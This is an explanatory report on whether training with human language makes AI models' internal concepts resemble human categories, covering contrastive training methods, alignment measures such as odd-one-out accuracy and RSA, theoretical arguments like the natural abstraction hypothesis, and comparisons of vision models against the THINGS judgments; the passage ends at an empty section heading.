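# Whether training on human language ties AI models' concepts to human categories

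## What a model's concept is and how its likeness to a human one is measured

Modern AI models learn from data how to sort the things they process, without being given definitions. An image model, for example, learns to compute a list of numbers for each photograph, called the model's representation of the photograph. The lists for dogs end up close to one another and far from the lists for trucks. A concept is a distinction that a model represents internally and uses, whether or not people have a word for it. Examples are "dog" in an image model and "pinned piece" in a chess program (a piece that cannot move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it).

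There are endless ways to divide the world into categories, and there is no obvious reason for a model to use the human ones. One hypothesis is that models trained on captions or other text come close to human categories because human language already contains them. For example, English has a common noun for dogs but none for objects that are taller than they are wide. A model that must connect photographs to English sentences will therefore need the concept of a dog much more often than the concept of a tall, narrow object.

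Discussions of this hypothesis tend to conflate three claims. The basic claim is that, other things being equal, training with language makes a model's concepts more human-like than training without it. A much stronger claim is that a model needs language to form human-like concepts. A single system that had human-like concepts without exposure to words would refute this second claim but not the first. The third claim is that later training, which relies less on human text, reverses the effect of language. The natural test of this claim is to compare the same model before and after the later training, because comparing models trained with and without captions cannot settle it.

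### How training shapes a representation

Training makes many small adjustments to a model's parameters to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model did on a batch of examples. A model tends to acquire the distinctions that help lower its loss, so its concepts depend largely on the choice of loss and data. Four kinds of training signal matter here.

CLIP learns by matching images with captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it at OpenAI on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. One network turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and another turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Given a batch of N pairs, there are N × N ways to put an image with a caption, and the model has to pick out the N that really occurred. Write s<sub>ij</sub> for the cosine similarity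 of image i and caption j, which is 1 when their vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct caption for image i, out of all the captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability it assigns to the correct image for caption i, out of all the images. The temperature τ, which the model also learns, controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect these probabilities. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs. A model that assigned equal probability to every pairing would have a loss of log 32,768, or about 10.4, and a perfect model would have a loss close to 0.

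Training moves the vectors of two photographs whose captions both mention a dog toward similar caption vectors, and so toward each other. Representing a visual difference that no caption reflects doesn't lower the loss, though training doesn't force the model to discard it either. English vocabulary also affected which images were in the training data. To collect the image-caption pairs, Radford and colleagues searched for text containing any of 500,000 queries, a list they built mainly from words that occur at least 100 times in English Wikipedia.

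Other image models learn without any words. SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, makes two altered copies of each image by random cropping, color distortion and blurring, and learns to match copies of the same original. Its loss has nearly the same form as CLIP's, with a second copy of the image in place of the caption. Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, treat this swap as perhaps the only difference between the two methods that can't be removed. The caption or second copy determines which inputs the model learns to treat as equivalent.

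That leaves room for human choices even when training involves no language. Chen and colleagues noticed that crops of one photograph usually share a distribution of colors, so a network could match them by color alone and learn little about objects. They distorted the colors to block this shortcut, which in effect made the model rely less on color. As they strengthened the distortion, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on SimCLR's representations rose from 59.6% to 63.2% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs.

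*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which trains a vision model without contrasting different images. A "student" network receives large and small crops of a photograph and learns to reproduce the output that a "teacher" network gives for the large crops. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's past parameters. Two adjustments to the teacher's output keep the networks from matching by giving the same output for every image: one prevents any single component of the output from dominating, and the other prevents all the components from becoming equal. After training on ImageNet without its labels, a small DINO model classified photographs with 78.3% accuracy when each photograph was assigned a label by a vote among its nearest neighbors in the model's representation. The neighborhoods largely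 followed human categories even though the model had never seen a category name. This counts against the idea that human-like concepts need language, but people took the photographs and chose them to illustrate named categories, which weakens the evidence.

Language models learn from text alone, by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss at position t is −log p(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t−1</sub>), where x<sub>t</sub> is the token at that position, so the loss is lower when the model gives the actual token a higher probability. "Spaniel" and "terrier" appear in similar contexts, and a model that represents them similarly can apply what it learns about one to the other. A model can also lower its loss by learning distinctions that nobody has a word for, such as differences in typing habits between kinds of web forum.

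The remaining training signal is reward. The model acts or produces an answer, something scores the result, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely by raising the expected score, the average of the score R(y) over outputs y that the model produces. This process doesn't require words. The classic test case is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess from the rules and the results of games against itself.

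Developers of language models apply these signals in stages. They first pretrain the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue any document but has no particular tendency to answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model then learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own answers and learns from their scores, now mostly on tasks such as mathematics and programming where a computer can check the result. Each stage starts from the parameters left by the previous one, so RL on a language model begins with whatever concepts the model has already learned from text. AlphaZero began with no concepts, so evidence about either system does not carry over directly to the other.

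### The odd-one-out task

*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. (The term does not refer to whether an AI's goals suit people.) Researchers can measure it by comparing which things each system treats as similar. They can't directly compare the lists of numbers that make up the representations, because the lists differ in length from model to model, the third number in one has no relation to the third number in another, and nobody can read a person's list.

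The odd-one-out task does this with three items at a time. Suppose model A represents an apple as (2, 1, 2), a banana as (1, 2, 2) and a tennis ball as (3, 0, 0). The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is u·v / (|u||v|), where u·v is the sum of the products of matching entries and |u| is the length of u. All three vectors have length 3. For the apple and the banana, u·v is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so their similarity is 8/9, or 0.89. Now suppose model B has the same vectors, except that the first number, which might track roundness, is three times as large.

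| Pair | Similarity in model A | Similarity in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Apple and banana | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Apple and tennis ball | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Banana and tennis ball | 0.33 | 0.73 |

The item outside the most similar pair is the odd one out. Model A leaves out the tennis ball, as a person thinking of fruit would, while Model B leaves out the banana.

A model's odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which it picks the same item as people do, and guessing would give one third. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, measured this accuracy for vision models on THINGS, a large set of human judgments about photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Because people often disagree about such triplets, no model can match every answer. The researchers who collected the judgments estimated the highest achievable accuracy at about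 67%, based on repeated answers to the same 1,000 triplets. A score of 50% is therefore halfway between guessing and that maximum.

A high score means that the model groups the tested objects as people do, but not necessarily on the same basis. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) broke down the choices of people and of an image classifier into a few dozen dimensions each, then deleted the dimensions one at a time to see which ones each choice depended on. In a sizable fraction of cases, the network and the people made the same choice based on different properties of the objects. The human choices depended mainly on what the objects were, while the network's depended more on how they looked.

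A low score also doesn't show that the human distinction is missing. Models A and B contain the same information and differ only in the weight on one part of it. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear transformation, which re-weights and mixes a model's numbers, to some of the human judgments. The transformed representations agreed with people substantially better on images left out of the fitting. THINGS is also poorly suited to finding concepts that have no name, because it covers things that have a concrete English noun.

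### Representational similarity analysis

Kriegeskorte and colleagues set out a more general comparison, usually abbreviated RSA, in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). They originally designed it to relate brain activity, behavior and computational models. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the steps. Researchers show both systems the same items and measure the distance between every pair of items within each system. The score is the correlation between the two resulting tables of distances. The distances can come from a person's judgments of dissimilarity or from patterns of activity in a brain region.

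Nili and colleagues recommend correlating the ranks of the distances instead of their sizes, because researchers seldom have reason to expect distances in a model to be proportional to those in a brain scan. In the fruit example, suppose a person judges apple and banana to be the closest pair, then apple and tennis ball, then banana and tennis ball. Model A puts the three pairs in the same order, so its rank correlation with the person is 1. Model B swaps the two closest pairs, so its correlation is 0.5. Real studies use dozens or hundreds of items, and 100 items give 4,950 distances.

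A single similarity score can hide differences between a model and people. The image classifier that Mahner and colleagues studied had a moderate correlation of 0.55 with people, but that figure alone didn't reveal the network's leaning toward appearance. A score can also understate similarity. RSA weights each feature by how much of the variation in a representation it accounts for, and easily computed features can dominate. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes two networks that both compute whether a sum is odd or even, yet each appears less similar to the other than to a third network that computes only simple linear features.

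A more basic problem is that a network's internal representation and what it computes can vary independently. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyzed a network that multiplies an input x by a matrix W<sub>1</sub> to get an internal representation, then multiplies that by W<sub>2</sub> to get its output. Inserting an invertible matrix Q after the first step and its inverse before the second leaves the output unchanged, because W<sub>2</sub>Q<sup>−1</sup>QW<sub>1</sub>x equals W<sub>2</sub>W<sub>1</sub>x, but it changes the internal representation and, in general, the table of distances. They could arrange the representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant without impairing the network's performance on its task. Two networks can also share a representation and compute different things from it. RSA still has some value, because networks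 that had to keep working when noise disturbed their parameters had much less freedom and needed representations that reflected the task. A resemblance between two systems may therefore point to shared constraints of this kind, but it does not establish that they do the same thing with what they represent.

### Linear probes

A linear probe tests for one chosen concept. The researcher gathers inputs with and without it, records the representation h that a finished model computes for each, and trains a simple classifier that outputs a weighted sum of the numbers, w·h + b. If the classifier sorts new inputs correctly, the concept is readable from the representation along the direction w. (Muttenthaler and colleagues also use the name for the linear transformation they fit to human judgments.)

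Probes can easily find properties that a model doesn't need for its task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports probes that recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to that task. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that a sufficiently flexible probe may itself learn the property from incidental cues. One check is selectivity, which compares the probe's accuracy on the real labels with its accuracy on arbitrary ones. If the probe does nearly as well on the arbitrary labels, its accuracy is not evidence that the model represents the property.

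Even a sound probe shows only that information is present. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks, urge care in drawing conclusions from that. To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to intervene. They can erase the information and see whether the model gets worse at its task, or they can "steer" the model by adding the concept's direction to the representation and watching its behavior change. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested both probing and steering in three language models, for truthfulness and for positive sentiment. In every model, the direction that best detected the concept was different from the one that worked best for steering. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) describes probes confined to directions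 that strongly affect the model's later computation, whereas ordinary probes also pick up directions that predict the concept but have little effect on that computation. The confined probes had slightly lower median accuracy, 90.4% against 93.8%, but they steered better, with median gains from 17% in one model to 118% in another.

*Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that the researcher has to name the property beforehand. This is the most important limitation for the comparison with people, because someone who tests a model for 200 human concepts and finds them all has learned nothing about how many other concepts it has, or whether its output depends mostly on those.

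### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder starts without a list of concepts. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite a model's representation h as a sum of features,

$$h \approx b + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_m d_m$$

where each d<sub>k</sub> is a fixed direction and a<sub>k</sub> is how strongly that feature is active for the input at hand. There are usually many more features than numbers in h. Training penalizes errors in the reconstruction and also penalizes activity, so that for any one input most of the a<sub>k</sub> are zero. The hope is that each feature will then stand for one intelligible thing. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were extracting features in this way from models with billions of parameters. Crosscoders, a later variant, can fit a shared set of features to two models at once.

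Good reconstruction shows that the features together account for most of the representation, but not that they are the units the model works with. Barez and colleagues list known failures: features that never activate, duplicates, concepts that split across several features, and sets of features that change when the same procedure starts from a different random seed.

Researchers can also reintroduce human categories when they name a feature. They usually look at the inputs that activate it most and choose a word that describes them. Mahner and colleagues found that this can mislead when they examined the dimensions they had extracted from a network, which are similarly sparse. One dimension looked like "animal" from its strongest examples, but it also responded strongly to cages and mesh, and hardly at all to some pictures of animals. A feature that fits no word may be an unfamiliar concept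 or an artifact of the decomposition, and researchers need further experiments to determine which.

### KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares what two models predict and takes no account of what goes on inside them. If P and Q are two probability distributions over the next token x, it is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose a base model gives "dog" and "cat" a probability of 0.5 each at some point in a sentence, and after further training gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence of the later prediction from the earlier one is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37. In the other direction it is 0.51, so the order matters. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Researchers average it over many passages to measure how much training has changed a model's predictions, and developers often add it as a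 penalty during RL to keep those predictions close to the original model's.

A low average means that the two models make nearly the same predictions on the passages tested. Sadeghi and Becker used this average on neutral sentences to equalize the side effects of steering in different directions, but they warn that directions with equal values on those sentences may still disrupt the task of interest by different amounts. A low value also doesn't prove that the internal concepts are the same, since the networks that Braun and colleagues analyzed kept identical outputs through large internal changes. A model whose concepts are unchanged can still score high after RL if it has learned a new answer layout or come to favor a few phrases.

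## Arguments from theory for and against the pull of language

Theoretical arguments about whether a model trained on language should end up with human concepts differ mainly on whether human categories come from language or from the world that language describes.

### Captions and the differences a model may ignore

CLIP's training favors the visual differences that captions reflect. People write the captions, and they mostly mention the categories they care about, so training should push the model toward human categories.

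For example, suppose the training data consist of four photographs: a dog facing left, a dog facing right, a truck facing left and a truck facing right. The dog photographs have the caption "a dog" and the truck photographs have the caption "a truck". The model represents these captions as (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The table gives the loss for three ways of representing the photographs, at a temperature of 0.1.

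| What the model distinguishes | Dog facing left, dog facing right | Truck facing left, truck facing right | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs from trucks | (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0) | 0.693 |
| Dogs from trucks, and left from right | (0.8, 0, 0.6), (0.8, 0, −0.6) | (0, 0.8, 0.6), (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.693 |
| Left from right only | (0, 0, 1), (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, 1), (0, 0, −1) | 1.386 |

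A model that guesses would have a loss of log 4, or 1.386, and a model that only distinguishes left from right does no better. The lowest possible loss is log 2, or 0.693, because each caption occurs twice and no model can tell the copies apart. A model can reach this by distinguishing dogs from trucks. Representing direction as well raises the loss by only about 0.0003, because the vectors have a fixed length and the part that encodes direction leaves less for matching the caption. If the captions were "facing left" and "facing right" instead, training on the same four photographs would reward the model for representing direction, and it could ignore the difference between dogs and trucks.

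Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, proved a more general result of this kind. They describe an image by variables such as shape, size and color, and allow captions to omit some variables and misstate others. In their example, the caption for a large black cat calls it a red cat, which gets the shape right, omits the size and misstates the color. They showed that when an idealized version of the loss is at its minimum, the image representation depends only on the variables that captions state reliably. More data doesn't change this if the captions keep omitting and misstating the same variables.

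Cai and colleagues also ran simulations with ten such variables. When the variables were independent, a small network could recover the stated ones almost perfectly from the trained representation, but could hardly recover the omitted ones. Correlating the variables made some of the omitted ones partly predictable. Real properties are often correlated, so a caption that mentions a polar bear also carries information about whiteness and snow.

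The proof is limited in two ways. Its idealized loss may not have the same minimum as CLIP's, and its image network has exactly as many output numbers as there are reliably stated variables, which leaves no room for anything else. But lack of room is probably not the only reason models discard what the text leaves out. In an experiment in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2023), the text never mentioned an object's rotation, the spotlight's position or the background color, and the trained models mostly discarded all three, regardless of the size of the representation.

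This argument is a good reason to expect training on language to make a model's concepts more like human ones. It doesn't show that human-like concepts require language, since any other training signal that made the same differences useful would have the same effect. It also implies that the wording of captions should matter even when the images stay the same, which Santurkar and colleagues have tested.

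### Predicting what people write

What people write depends on the concepts they use, so a language model that predicts their writing well should come to represent those concepts. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay hosted by the University of Chicago, partly accepts a stronger view, that learning a language automatically means learning the categories its words stand for.

Leo Gao, an AI alignment researcher, accepts part of the argument. People have a procedure for deciding whether an object is a tree, and a model that predicts human text benefits from representing this procedure, including its mistakes. Someone who mistakes a plastic tree for a real one will write "tree", and the model has to predict that word. But this procedure can give answers that don't match what people mean by "tree", and people could correct these mistakes by studying biology. Gao argues that predicting text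 gives a model no incentive to learn the corrected concept.

The objection only slightly weakens the claim that language makes a model's categories more human-like. Tests such as the odd-one-out task measure how people sort things, so a model that reproduces their fallible method should do well. The objection matters more to someone who wants to give an AI a goal in human terms, because the AI might accept things that merely look like trees. Gao may also underestimate how often people write about their corrections. People sometimes write that a tree turned out to be plastic, and botanists write about trees too, so a model that predicts text well needs some way to represent the difference between real trees and lookalikes.

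Gao also raises a more troubling possibility for the hypothesis, which is that a very capable model might make most of its predictions with its own concepts and use human-like ones only to predict people. It might not even need a separate set of human-like concepts for that. He expects the model's own concepts to diverge further from human ones as it becomes more capable, although he is more optimistic about concepts that are useful to almost any system. If he is right, researchers could still find human concepts with probes in a model that no longer uses them for most of its computation.

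Predicting tokens is also an odd task by human standards. Gao notes that one tokenizer has four unrelated tokens for "tree", depending on capitalization and whether a space precedes it, while the word's different meanings share those tokens. Some of the training text, such as computer logs, doesn't come from people. Learning non-human distinctions can therefore help a model predict text, but learning human ones still helps too.

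### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Perhaps a model could get human concepts directly from the world. This is an implication of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides it into three claims:

- For most physical systems, a small amount of information is enough to predict their effects on anything far away.
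- The concepts people use in everyday thought and language are summaries of this information.
- A wide variety of learning systems will arrive at approximately the same summaries.

His standard example is a gas in a box. The molecules collide so chaotically that almost all information about their exact positions and velocities soon becomes useless for prediction. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume remain useful, and people describe gases using quantities like these. If all three claims are true, a model that has never encountered a word should still acquire most human concepts.

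Part of the hypothesis now has a mathematical form. Two agents can make identical predictions using different hidden variables, a problem that the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which one agent's variables must be functions of the other's. Let X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> be measurements of two distant regions of the gas. A variable Λ mediates between them if they are independent given Λ:

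$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

A variable Λ′ is redundant if either measurement alone determines it. Temperature approximately satisfies both conditions. If one agent's model contains a mediating variable Λ and another agent's model contains a redundant variable Λ′, then Λ determines Λ′, and the first agent can work out the second agent's concept from its own. This is because X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are independent once Λ is fixed, but each still determines Λ′. Two independent measurements can always give the same value of Λ′ only if it has just one possible value. Wentworth and Lorell show that their results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

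*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls natural latents "a first answer" to whether an alien mind could have concepts that ours cannot express. The theorem about natural latents assumes that the two agents already make the same predictions, and it doesn't establish that "dog" or "promise" satisfies its conditions. The survey also describes Richens, Everitt and Abel's proof that an agent able to pursue a broad enough range of multi-step goals must have an accurate predictive model of its environment, in the sense that an algorithm can extract one from the agent's choices. This result would apply to a system that had never seen language, but it leaves open which variables the system uses.

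*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a weaker alternative based on convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to swim fast, whereas squid have no backbone and evolved a very different shape. In the same way, learning systems would share concepts to the extent that their data, training pressures and architectures are similar. The essay predicts that aliens would have arithmetic and a concept of solid objects, and would be more likely to acquire concepts such as money and promises if they trained on human data. On this view, language contributes to a system's concepts beyond what the physical world provides.

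The essay's main evidence that such agreement can be fragile comes from image classifiers. They usually label ordinary photographs as people would, but a barely visible change can make a classifier label a picture of an apple as a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on each image at several resolutions at once, and changing their labels then required alterations that made sense to people. For example, a picture of a cloud altered to be classified as a mountain gained a dark contour, and the cloud's white pixels became snow. The improvement came from how the classifiers processed images, without any additional language.

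Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The essay *an ontology of representations limits of universality* objects that the models are converging on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories record it. Evidence that models converge would not by itself decide between these two hypotheses.

### Color categories in naming games

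If the world determined which concepts are most useful, agents that learned separately in it should end up with the same ones. Steels and Belpaeme tested this for color with simulated agents in *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language* (2005). All the agents had the same color vision, based on a standard model of human perception. In each round, an agent saw four chips from a set of 1,269 and had to find a color category that fit one chosen chip and none of the others. If it failed, it added a category or adjusted an existing one.

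In another version, the agents also played a guessing game in pairs. The speaker named the category of the chosen chip with an invented word, and the hearer pointed to the chip it thought the speaker meant. If the hearer was wrong, the speaker pointed to the right chip and the hearer adjusted its categories and vocabulary. Success strengthened both the word and its category. In a third version, agents inherited their categories and used no words. Those best at telling chips apart survived and produced slightly mutated copies.

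Steels and Belpaeme measured how much the agents' sets of categories differed, with zero meaning identical sets. They ran each version with five separate populations.

| How agents acquired categories | Difference within a population | Difference between populations |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent learned alone | 9.2 to 9.8 | 10.1 to 11.3 |
| Agents inherited categories | 0.05 to 0.40 | 3.7 to 6.3 |
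| Agents learned while naming colors | 0.30 to 0.55 | 3.8 to 6.1 |

Agents that learned alone became almost perfect at telling the chips apart, but they used different categories. Naming made the categories within a population nearly identical, though separate populations still settled on different ones. Inheritance had a similar effect, so language is not the only way to coordinate categories.

A defender of natural abstractions could reply that a set of color chips lacks the statistical structure of the real world. Steels and Belpaeme therefore repeated the experiment in which agents did not name colors, this time using colors from photographs of nature and of cities. The agents' categories became more similar to each other but still differed considerably. The photographs also did little to make the categories more like human ones. Categories that a clustering algorithm extracted from the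 nature photographs had a correlation of 0.615 with human color categories, compared with 0.562 for those from random colors.

These simulations involved no human language, so naming made the agents' categories more like one another's, not more like people's. A model trained on human text is more like a newcomer to a community that already has its categories. Steels and Belpaeme simulated this case too, by regularly replacing an agent with an untrained one. The newcomers learned the existing words and categories, and communication kept working unless agents were replaced too often.

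It is unclear how far the result extends beyond color. Harnad (2005), in *Language and the game of life*, objects that color categories are unrepresentative of categories in general. He also argues that language evolved to let people acquire categories through instruction, a much richer use of words than naming objects in view. Jameson, in *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations*, notes that the simulation omits much of the variation in how people perceive color. Harnad's first objection seems the most important here. Colors vary continuously, so many ways of dividing them work about equally well, and convention has a large influence on which one people use. Language has less influence on how people separate dogs from trucks, because these differ in many ways at once.

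### Concepts that may not translate

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, contrasts his hypothesis with a view he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, that powerful AI systems will use concepts fundamentally alien to people, at least where it matters most. In an extreme version of this view, translating a human concept faithfully into the system's terms would take more space than the system has. Wentworth thinks there is perhaps a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this.

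Yudkowsky's reply to Wentworth is more moderate. He expects some agreement on concepts that are purely for predicting the natural world, and he wouldn't be surprised if an AI had thoughts about electrons. He expects less agreement on concepts that concern possible actions, and much less on concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand". An AI that has nothing like human effort might instead have categories for which of its methods work on a problem. This suggests that RL, which trains a model to act, would make its concepts diverge more from human ones than training it to predict would.

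A model trained on human text does have a reason to learn these concepts, because people constantly write about what they find easy or appealing. Another participant in the discussion argues that, to predict people, a system will explicitly represent their values, including values they can't articulate well. The participant compares this to predicting students' mistakes on a math problem, which is easier for someone who knows the correct answer. If this argument is right, it also weakens Gao's claim that text prediction gives a model no reason to learn what people are trying to mean. But the participant sees little reason to expect the AI's own values to be related to the human values it represents.

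### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, a researcher who studies the internals of neural networks, drew a curve of how easily people can interpret models as the models get stronger. In his curve, very simple models are easy to interpret, and somewhat stronger models are harder because they have learned confused concepts. For example, a weak language model might have muddled, separate representations of "cheese" and the French word "fromage", where a stronger one has a single clear concept. Interpretation then gets easier as the concepts become clearer and more human-like, and harder again when the models surpass people and develop concepts that people lack.

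Olah has since said he made the chart for a talk around 2017 to convey a vague intuition, and that people shouldn't take it too seriously. He does think models in some cases become harder to understand and then easier. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found no such recovery. It used more than 120,000 human responses to measure how well people could interpret 767 units in nine vision models. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

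This is evidence against the predicted rise in interpretability, but weaker evidence about concepts. A network can represent more features than it has neurons, so that each neuron responds to several unrelated things. This phenomenon, called superposition, would make a model hard to interpret neuron by neuron even if all its concepts were human. The curve also rests on the assumption that models must pass through human concepts to become more capable. A model might reach human-level performance with different but equally useful concepts.

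*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* accepts the final decline only for some concepts. Once a model has learned to recognize dogs by the same features people use, there may be no better way to recognize them. Physics and mathematics are different, because people keep replacing the concepts in these fields with more useful ones. The essay also predicts new concepts in specialized domains, where the activity comes before the concepts, just as the concept of a pawn would have had no use before chess existed.

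### What each position predicts

Most of the entries below are inferences, since few of these authors made predictions about particular kinds of training. The first two columns of predictions separate the natural abstraction hypothesis from the argument from captions, and the last column matters more for the views of Gao and Yudkowsky. (Theorems on language drift address the separate question of whether a model's wording moves away from ordinary human use.)

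| Position | Models trained with captions | Image models trained without captions | Language models after extensive RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions determine what a model may ignore | Human-like for distinctions that captions mention | Depends on which differences the training method makes useful | Distinctions that earn reward become more important |
| Predicting text requires human concepts | Human-like where captions reflect the writers' concepts | No particular reason to be human-like | Human concepts remain where they are still useful |
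| Gao's objection | Match how people label things, including mistakes | No specific prediction | The model's main concepts diverge as capability grows, even if it keeps human ones for predicting people |
| Natural abstraction hypothesis | Human-like | About as human-like as with captions | Still human-like |
| Convergent abstraction hypothesis | More human-like, especially for social concepts | Human-like for basic concepts such as solid objects | Agreement may break down under strong optimization |
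| Yudkowsky's view | Some agreement on concepts for predicting nature | Some agreement on concepts for predicting nature | Most divergence in concepts about actions and the model itself |
| Olah's curve | Depends on the model's strength | Depends on the model's strength | Concepts become alien once the model surpasses people |
| Naming games | Close to the categories of the people who wrote the captions | Useful categories that differ from model to model | Categories may drift if communicating with people no longer affects training |

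## Comparisons of finished vision models with human similarity judgments

If captions make a model's concepts more human-like, a model trained on captions should group objects more as people do than a model trained only on images. Researchers can test this by comparing existing models against the same human judgments. Models trained on captions or on very large labeled collections usually match those judgments better, but how much better depends heavily on the method of comparison.

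### The THINGS judgments

Most of these comparisons use THINGS, a set of odd-one-out judgments about 1,854 kinds of object. People recruited online made the judgments, some of which are much easier than others. For example, a candelabra is the obvious odd one out when grouped with a cat and a dog, but there is no obvious choice among a knife, a table and a candelabra.

In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues used the first 1.46 million choices, from 5,301 people. The collection has since grown to about 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people, which still cover less than half a percent of the roughly one billion possible triplets. Some studies therefore use a summary of the choices that describes each object with 66 numbers, which can be used to calculate the distance between any two objects.

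The triplets are random, so they seldom contain two closely related objects. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) point out that the choices therefore mostly reflect broad categories such as animals or vehicles. A model can do well on THINGS without making the finer distinctions that people make.

### Scores by type of training

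The table gives odd-one-out accuracy for some of the models Muttenthaler and colleagues tested. Guessing would give 33.3%, and the highest achievable accuracy is about 67%. The last column gives the accuracy after a linear transformation fitted to human choices. ResNet and ViT are network designs, and MoCo-v2 is a close relative of SimCLR.

| Model | Training data | Accuracy | Accuracy after transformation |
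|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | ImageNet photographs, no labels | 39.6% | 50.1% |
| SwAV | ImageNet photographs, no labels | 42.3% | 51.8% |
| SimCLR | ImageNet photographs, no labels | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| MoCo-v2 | ImageNet photographs, no labels | 47.9% | 55.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, 1,000 labels | 38.3% | 50.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 1,000 labels | 50.9% | 56.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | Larger version of ImageNet with many more labels | 44.6% | 56.5% |
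| ViT-G/14 | 3 billion photographs, about 30,000 labels | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 400 million captioned images | 46.7% | 60.6% |

Making a model larger or better at classification did not reliably make it more human-like. Across all the models, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of only 0.099 with THINGS accuracy. For example, the older network VGG-11 classified ImageNet photographs less accurately than one of the ViT models (69% against 81%) but agreed with people on more triplets (52% against 42%). The triplet format doesn't explain the weak correlation, because when Muttenthaler and colleagues built similar triplets from the broad categories of another labeled image collection, the correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.70.

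The training method mattered more. SimCLR and MoCo-v2, which are trained to tell different photographs apart, matched human judgments more often than SwAV and two other methods that are trained only to bring matching views together, although those three classified ImageNet images more accurately.

The evidence about captions is mixed. Before the transformation, the CLIP model in the table matched human judgments slightly less often than MoCo-v2, which was trained without any text. After the transformation, every model trained on captions scored between about 60% and 61%, well ahead of the ImageNet models. But ViT-G/14 did just as well without captions. Because its labels are human category names, its score could mean that language supervision in general makes concepts more human-like, but it could equally be due to training on a huge and varied set of photographs.

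The number of training images probably doesn't fully explain the advantage, because the models trained on captions had similar scores despite training sets ranging from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. The advantage also varied by concept. After the transformation, the caption-trained models and ViT-G/14 were far better than the others on triplets that depended on the concept of sports equipment. On triplets that depended on the concept of vehicles, the caption-trained models were among the worst before the transformation.

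Training on captioned images isn't enough to produce a high score. In *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models*, Linhardt, Morik and colleagues (2024) tested three versions of Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text. It learned from a collection of billions of captioned images by removing artificial noise from pictures, with the caption as a hint. Its best layers scored only 43% to 45%, about the same as image-only models trained on ImageNet. CLIP has to match each image to its caption, while Stable Diffusion has to reconstruct the image, including details that the caption omits. This difference could explain the low scores. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that reconstruction may work against human-like representations, but they did not test this separately.

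### What a linear transformation recovers

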